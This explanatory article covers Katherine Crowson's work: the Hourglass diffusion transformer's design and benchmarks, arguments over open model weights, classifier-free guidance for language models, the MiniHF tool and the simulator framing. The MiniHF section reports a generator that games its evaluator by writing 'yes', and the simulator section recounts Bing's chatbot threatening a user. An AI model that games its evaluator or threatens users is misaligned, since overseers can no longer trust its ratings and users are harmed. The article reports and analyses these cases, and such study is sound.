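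A transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. In its attention layers, every token draws information from every other token, so *n* tokens require *n*² comparisons. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image cut into 4 × 4 pixel patches has 256 × 256 = 65,536 tokens, which require about 4.3 billion comparisons per layer.

The Hourglass model starts with all 65,536 tokens but processes the image at several resolutions:

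1. At each level, it merges every 2 × 2 block of tokens into one. The grid shrinks from 256 × 256 to 128, 64, 32 and finally 16 tokens a side.
2. It then reverses the process and splits each token into four, level by level.
3. On the way back up, it mixes the new tokens with those saved from the same level on the way down, which still hold the fine detail. The model learns the proportions of the mixture during training.

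At the three finest levels, attention is local, so each token attends only to a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. At the two coarsest levels, attention is global, so any part of the image can influence any other. The global levels keep the image coherent, for example by matching the two sides of a face, and the local levels improve texture and edges.

Local attention at the finest level needs 65,536 × 49 comparisons, or about 3.2 million. Each coarser level has a quarter as many tokens, so all the local levels together need less than 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times as many comparisons as the finest one. When the side of the image doubles, engineers add one local level on the outside and the global levels stay the same size, so total computation rises about fourfold, in line with the number of pixels. In a plain transformer, the computation for attention would rise sixteenfold. This linear scaling holds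 when the side doubles, but at sizes in between, the number of levels stays the same and the computation for global attention grows quadratically with the number of pixels.

The team calculated how many billions of operations one pass through a small model takes, and compared this with the number for DiT, a plain diffusion transformer, at a similar size and also working on pixels.

| Image side in pixels | DiT | Hourglass |
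|---|---|---|
| 128 | 106 | 31 |
| 256 | 657 | 65 |
| 512 | 6,341 | 198 |

At 1024 pixels, the Hourglass model uses over 100 times fewer operations than DiT. However, people normally run DiT on compressed images to avoid this much computation, so the table does not show that the Hourglass model needs less computation than latent diffusion. Operation counts also don't measure running time. According to the *k-diffusion* README, the neighbourhood attention needs custom GPU code, and the version without it is slower and performs less well.

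### Results on faces and ImageNet

The main measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and compare the mean μ and covariance *C* of the resulting feature vectors:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)<sup>1/2</sup>)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. FID compares whole collections, so it can miss faults in single pictures. It can also miss anything the classifier's features don't capture.

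On 1024-pixel face photographs from the FFHQ dataset, an Hourglass model with 85 million parameters had an FID of 5.23, compared with 2.02 for the best GAN, StyleGAN-XL. Crowson and colleagues call 5.23 the best result for a diffusion model, but they compared it with only one other, NCSN++ from 2021. Sampling from NCSN++ was so slow that they made this comparison with 5,000 images instead of 50,000, and the Hourglass model scored 8.48 to NCSN++'s 53.52. Earlier research had found FID unreliable on FFHQ and biased towards GANs, so the team also computed the distance with features from DINOv2, a newer image network. On that measure their model scored 149 and the best GAN 249. The DINOv2 result is stronger evidence for the Hourglass model because that distance matches human preferences better.

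On ImageNet at 256 pixels, the model scored well but did not get the best result. The table gives results without classifier-free guidance for some of the models the team compared.

| Model | Works on | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | pixels | 554 million | 10.94 |
| DiT-XL/2 | compressed images | 675 million | 9.62 |
| Hourglass | pixels | 557 million | 6.92 |
| MaskDiT | compressed images | 736 million | 5.69 |
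| RIN | pixels | 410 million | 4.51 |
| VDM++ | pixels | 2 billion | 2.40 |

With light guidance, the Hourglass model's FID fell to 3.21. The model trained for 7.6 days on eight H100 GPUs and generated each image in 50 steps, compared with 250 for DiT and 1,000 for RIN. RIN did better with fewer parameters, but it feeds its earlier estimates back into the network during sampling. The Hourglass team left this technique out to keep their method simple.

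### Which parts of the design mattered

The team built the model up one change at a time and measured FID at 128 pixels. The models in these tests had 105 to 130 million parameters and were trained for much less time than the full models, so their scores are far worse.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| DiT | 42.03 |
| Basic hourglass, global attention everywhere | 50.76 |
| + neighbourhood attention | 51.07 |
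| + gated feedforward layers | 44.36 |
| + rotary position encoding | 41.41 |
| + new loss weighting | 27.74 |
| DiT with the team's layers, training setup and loss weighting | 30.71 |

The first hourglass version needed less computation than DiT but scored worse. Changes to the layers and to the encoding of each patch's position raised its score to DiT's level. The loss weighting, which is separate from the hourglass structure, gave by far the largest gain, and it improved DiT almost as much. The hourglass structure mostly saves computation. The final version needed less than a third of DiT's operations and scored slightly better.

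The weighting determines how much each noise level counts in training. A common choice is 1/σ², which gives nearly clean images very high weights, such as 10,000 at σ = 0.01. The team used 1/(σ² + 1/4), which never exceeds 4. An existing method, Min-SNR, limits the weight with a sharp cut-off and scored 35.62 with the same limit. The team measured a large benefit from their smooth version, a modest change to a published idea.

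The evidence that the design improves with size is weaker. The team trained models of about 140, 300 and 560 million parameters for the same number of steps, all with 4-pixel patches, and FID worsened with size, from 21.6 to 24.0 to 29.3. They blamed a learning rate that was too high for the larger models. That is plausible, because the largest design reached 6.92 after longer training with bigger batches, but they did not repeat the comparison with better settings. With 16-pixel patches, larger models scored better, though the pictures were poor.

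Crowson shares first authorship with Stefan Baumann of LMU Munich and the independent developer Alex Birch, and the paper does not identify who contributed which ideas. The hourglass structure came from earlier work on language models. The team tested the model only on faces and ImageNet categories, without text prompts. They thought it would also suit text-to-image generation and image enlargement, and suggested running it on compressed images to reach resolutions of several megapixels.

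## Open releases, language models and AI risk

Crowson has released a lot of code and data but has written little about why. The fullest argument for openness with Crowson's name on it is in the VQGAN-CLIP paper. That paper has seven authors, and Stella Biderman led the writing, so the argument may not match Crowson's views in every detail.

### The case for open development

Crowson and colleagues wanted more people to be able to generate and edit images, so they kept the method small enough for the GPUs that Google lent out for free. They knew that researchers with better hardware could improve the pictures by combining several models, and left that to others. They gathered from casual conversations, rather than systematic study, that most people who adapted the method did so in notebooks, partly because these users didn't think of themselves as programmers and partly because they had no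 computer that could run it.

Free access of this kind still depends on companies. People can keep a copy of a notebook, but they need a machine to run it on, and Google can withdraw its GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing for many of the paper's experiments and for the free demo on EleutherAI's server.

The VQGAN-CLIP paper also argues that developing the method in public helped it succeed quickly. It counts five research groups that added components to the method within about a year, three that tested their own models by swapping them in for VQGAN or CLIP, and two that used diffusion models in place of the GAN. Work like this requires code and weights, because people can't swap the parts of a model they can only use through a website. Some of the credit belongs to Murdock's Big Sleep, which had already made much of the same loop public. But Big Sleep was also an open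 release, so the point about openness still holds.

It is harder to show that open development is faster than closed development. The paper's best comparison is with Murdock's unreleased combination of VQGAN and CLIP, and Crowson's version was the one that spread. But private laboratories were also moving fast. By May 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen were producing some of the most impressive images, and neither company had released the weights.

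The last part of the argument concerns OpenAI's refusal to let the authors study the full DALL-E and GLIDE models. They write that nobody had any way to verify, "other than the word of OpenAI employees", that these models existed or performed as described. They blame unequal power in the field for researchers accepting such claims as science. Biderman co-wrote two of the four works they cite for this, so the point may be mainly Biderman's.

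It was excessive to doubt that the models existed, since OpenAI had published a smaller GLIDE, which let outsiders check that the method worked. The authors were right that outsiders couldn't check the results of the full models, but OpenAI could have solved that by giving researchers private access, as the authors had asked. The need for verification is therefore a weaker argument for open weights than the need to take models apart and modify them.

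### Data and model weights

Crowson and John David Pressman also released Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a dataset of AI-generated images with ratings from users of an image-making bot. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the dataset has over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts, and over 176,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. At least a quarter of the images therefore seem to have no rating. Researchers can use such ratings to train models like the one Stability AI used to choose training images for Stable Diffusion.

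The users agreed to put their prompts, images and ratings in the public domain under CC0, so anyone can reuse the data for any purpose without asking or paying. This avoids a common problem with images collected from the web, whose owners usually haven't agreed to their use in training.

The largest language model that Crowson repackaged is Llama 3.1 405B. Crowson's Hugging Face profile dates the compressed copy to 24 July 2024, a day after Meta released the original. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Crowson compressed it with a method called AWQ, which usually stores each parameter in 4 bits. That reduces the model to a little over 200 gigabytes, so it fits on one such server. The copy is almost certainly of the base model, because its file name lacks the word "Instruct", which Meta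 uses for its assistant models.

The copies of Mistral 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B are in safetensors, a file format that cannot run hidden code when loaded. All three copies made existing models easier or safer to use. Meta, Mistral and the OpenLLaMA developers had decided to release the weights, and few people seem to have relied on Crowson's versions. The Llama copy had 34 recent downloads in April 2025.

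### Irreversible releases

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers can block a user, fix a fault for everyone or shut the model down. A developer that releases the weights cannot do any of this to copies people have downloaded, and anyone with enough skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

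Crowson's work shows how hard it is to predict what people will do with a release. With CLIP guidance, OpenAI's ImageNet models produced images that OpenAI had thought they could not produce, and the filtered GLIDE produced some hateful imagery. But releasing the filtered GLIDE added little risk, since an older public model did about as well. The risk a release adds depends on what people can already do, and that comparison is less reassuring when a model is far more capable than anything public.

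The VQGAN-CLIP paper does not address misuse, but one of its tests is relevant to some artists' worry that their work will be imitated. The authors generated pictures from prompts such as "a painting by" followed by an artist's name, then ran them through Google's reverse image search. Each time, the closest match was a real painting by that artist. In a related test, they imitated several painters, including Julie Mehretu, who is still working. The authors treat these results as a success and do not discuss whether an artist might object.

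Web searches turn up no reply from Crowson to the misuse objection, and no personal statement on when developers should release or withhold weights.

### Guidance for language models

Crowson's clearest contribution to thinking about language models is technical. On 3 January 2022, two weeks after OpenAI published GLIDE, Crowson outlined on Twitter how classifier-free guidance could work in autoregressive models, which generate a sequence one token at a time. Language models work this way, as did the original DALL-E, which generated a picture as a sequence of codes. The developer of a public reimplementation of DALL-E added the method and credited Crowson. The example in the code hides the caption in 20% of training cases, the same share as in GLIDE.

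At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token *w* twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the logarithms:

log *p*′(*w*) = log *p*(*w* | no prompt) + *s* · [log *p*(*w* | prompt) − log *p*(*w* | no prompt)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and *s* is the guidance scale, as it is for images. With *s* = 2, each token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the prompt, divided by its probability without the prompt.

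Suppose the prompt asks for a story about the sea and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Without prompt | With prompt | Guided, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| house | 60% | 40% | 13% |
| car | 30% | 20% | 7% |

For "ship", the calculation gives 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6. The other two words give about 0.27 and 0.13, for a total of 2, so "ship" gets a probability of 1.6 / 2 = 80%. "Ship" and "house" were equally likely with the prompt, but "house" gets a lower result because it was even more likely without the prompt.

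*Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez et al., 2024) tested guidance on ordinary language models, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, applying it only during text generation. Guidance improved results in question answering, reasoning, code generation and translation by about as much as doubling the number of parameters. It roughly doubles the computation, because the model runs twice for each token, so its main saving over a model twice the size is in memory.

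Sanchez and colleagues' most striking result was on LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage. With guidance, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. LAMBADA suits the method unusually well because the last word depends on the earlier text and guidance strengthens that text's influence, so the result does not mean LLaMA 7B is the better model in general. Crowson had proposed guidance for autoregressive models more than a year before this work first appeared, but Sanchez and colleagues supplied the broad evidence that it helps with text.

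Guidance involves a trade-off here, as it does in images. When researchers applied it to image captioning with *s* = 2, the captions became more specific, and a program found the right picture from its caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5%. But the captions became less like those people had written for the same pictures, and their score on a standard measure of this similarity fell from 126.1 to 78.6.

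### Crowson's correction on joint distributions

Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a theoretical problem with using guidance one token at a time in *Guidance* (2022). Guiding each token is different from guiding the text as a whole, because the program adjusts the probabilities at every step without accounting for what could come later.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model can write only four phrases, and that without a prompt each has a probability of 25%. The prompt changes the probabilities as follows:

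| Phrase | With prompt | Whole phrase guided, *s* = 2 | Each word guided, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red boat | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| red car | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| blue boat | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| blue car | 25% | 17% | 25% |

Guiding the whole phrase favours "red boat", which fits the prompt best, but guiding each word separately does not. The first word is equally likely to be "red" or "blue" with or without the prompt, so guidance doesn't change those odds. After "red" the only possible word is "boat", and after "blue" both options for the second word remain equally likely.

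Dieleman suspected that guidance worked so well in diffusion models because they apply it to the whole image at once. On 29 May 2022, three days after publishing the post, he added a correction from Crowson. She pointed out that a diffusion model works at each step with the distribution of images at the current noise level, so guidance changes that distribution and not the distribution of clean images. Dieleman accepted that this cast doubt on the claim that diffusion guidance acts on the true distribution of whole images.

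Crowson's correction weakens the theoretical case for diffusion without showing that guidance works the same way in diffusion models and language models. Both make a series of local adjustments, but a diffusion model adjusts every part of the image at each step, while a language model adjusts one token and then cannot change it. Dieleman thought only experiments could settle whether this difference matters in practice. The later results on text show that guiding one token at a time is useful, but not whether guiding a whole text would work better.

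### MiniHF

MiniHF is a program for running and training language models on one's own hardware. Pressman (JD-P), who hosts the project, says in its README that people usually write prompts that resemble documents a model has already seen. MiniHF lets them invent a new kind of document and train the model to continue it.

The program uses two models. The generator writes text, and the evaluator judges it. Each consists of an existing language model plus a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that users can train cheaply while the original weights stay fixed. A search procedure called Weave combines them:

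1. The generator writes several short continuations of the text.
2. The program asks the evaluator a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it fits the user's instructions, and uses the probabilities of the two answers to calculate a score.
3. It extends the promising continuations and passes average scores back to earlier branches, so that a branch gets credit for what can follow from it.

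In an earlier tool called Loom, people chose between branches by hand, which JD-P considered too much mental work. The first versions of MiniHF trained an evaluator on the user's own ratings, but it needed many ratings to be useful. Asking questions of a model that already follows instructions let users start without any ratings.

Users can also train the generator on the evaluator's judgments. They write a list of principles, which the README calls a constitution, and training makes the generator more likely to produce text that the evaluator rates highly. The evaluator stays frozen. If it changed along with the generator, it could come to give high ratings to whatever the generator had started to write.

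Freezing the evaluator does not fix its mistakes. According to the README, a generator trained for too long ends up just writing "yes". This is probably because the generator's text comes shortly before the evaluator's answer, and language models tend to repeat text in their recent context. A reply full of "yes" can therefore make the evaluator more likely to answer "yes", whatever the question. CLIP-guided image generators had a similar problem with misleadingly high CLIP scores.

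The example question in the README is whether a story is turning into a wedding party. This is probably a joke about an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a language model so heavily to produce positive text that its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt. The question also includes an instruction for the evaluator to answer no if it suspects a trick, so the developers already expected the generator to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

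Crowson's part in MiniHF is only partly documented. In July 2023 Crowson uploaded a MiniHF evaluator built on OpenLLaMA 7B, which is good evidence that Crowson worked on that component. The README refers to more than one author but does not mention Crowson, so it does not show who designed Weave or the training method.

### Base models, simulators and AI risk

The README includes an essay that calls language models "literature simulators". The essay seems to be Pressman's, since it opens with a quotation signed by Pressman and nothing in it connects its claims to Crowson. Pressman argues that a model first learns which words occur together, but eventually has to learn something about meaning to keep improving its predictions. Given a prompt, the model then produces the document that it predicts would contain that text, and a fictional autobiography works as well for this as a real one.

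This is close to the simulator framing, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. In this view, a base model can imitate many characters without sharing the goals of any of them. If a prompt begins a conversation with a villain, the model continues it as the villain, and a different prompt produces a different character from the same weights.

The simulator framing offers one explanation of why a chatbot's behaviour can change abruptly. Petillo begins *Interview with Robert Kralisch on Simulators* with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 gave mostly ordinary answers but threatened one user and insisted to another that it had been a "good Bing". On this view, the conversation had led the model to play a different character. It is therefore risky to infer a model's goals from one conversation, but the character could still do harm if the model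 can act on what it writes.

Critics object that training a model as an assistant changes what it does. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to a statement being true. A base model imitating people's answers might say "yes" in 80% of its replies and "no" in the rest, but developers want an assistant to say "probably" every time. The more this training narrows the model's behaviour, the less the simulator framing may apply to it. The objection matters less for the Llama and Mistral models that Crowson shared, which had no assistant training.

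Neither sharing base models nor working with Pressman commits Crowson to the simulator framing. Web searches found no post by Crowson about the framing, whether base models have goals or how assistant training changes them. They also found no statement by Crowson on AI risk from 2026 or earlier, including any estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Crowson may have discussed these subjects on Twitter, now X, which search engines cover poorly. Other writers have relayed several of Crowson's technical remarks from the site.
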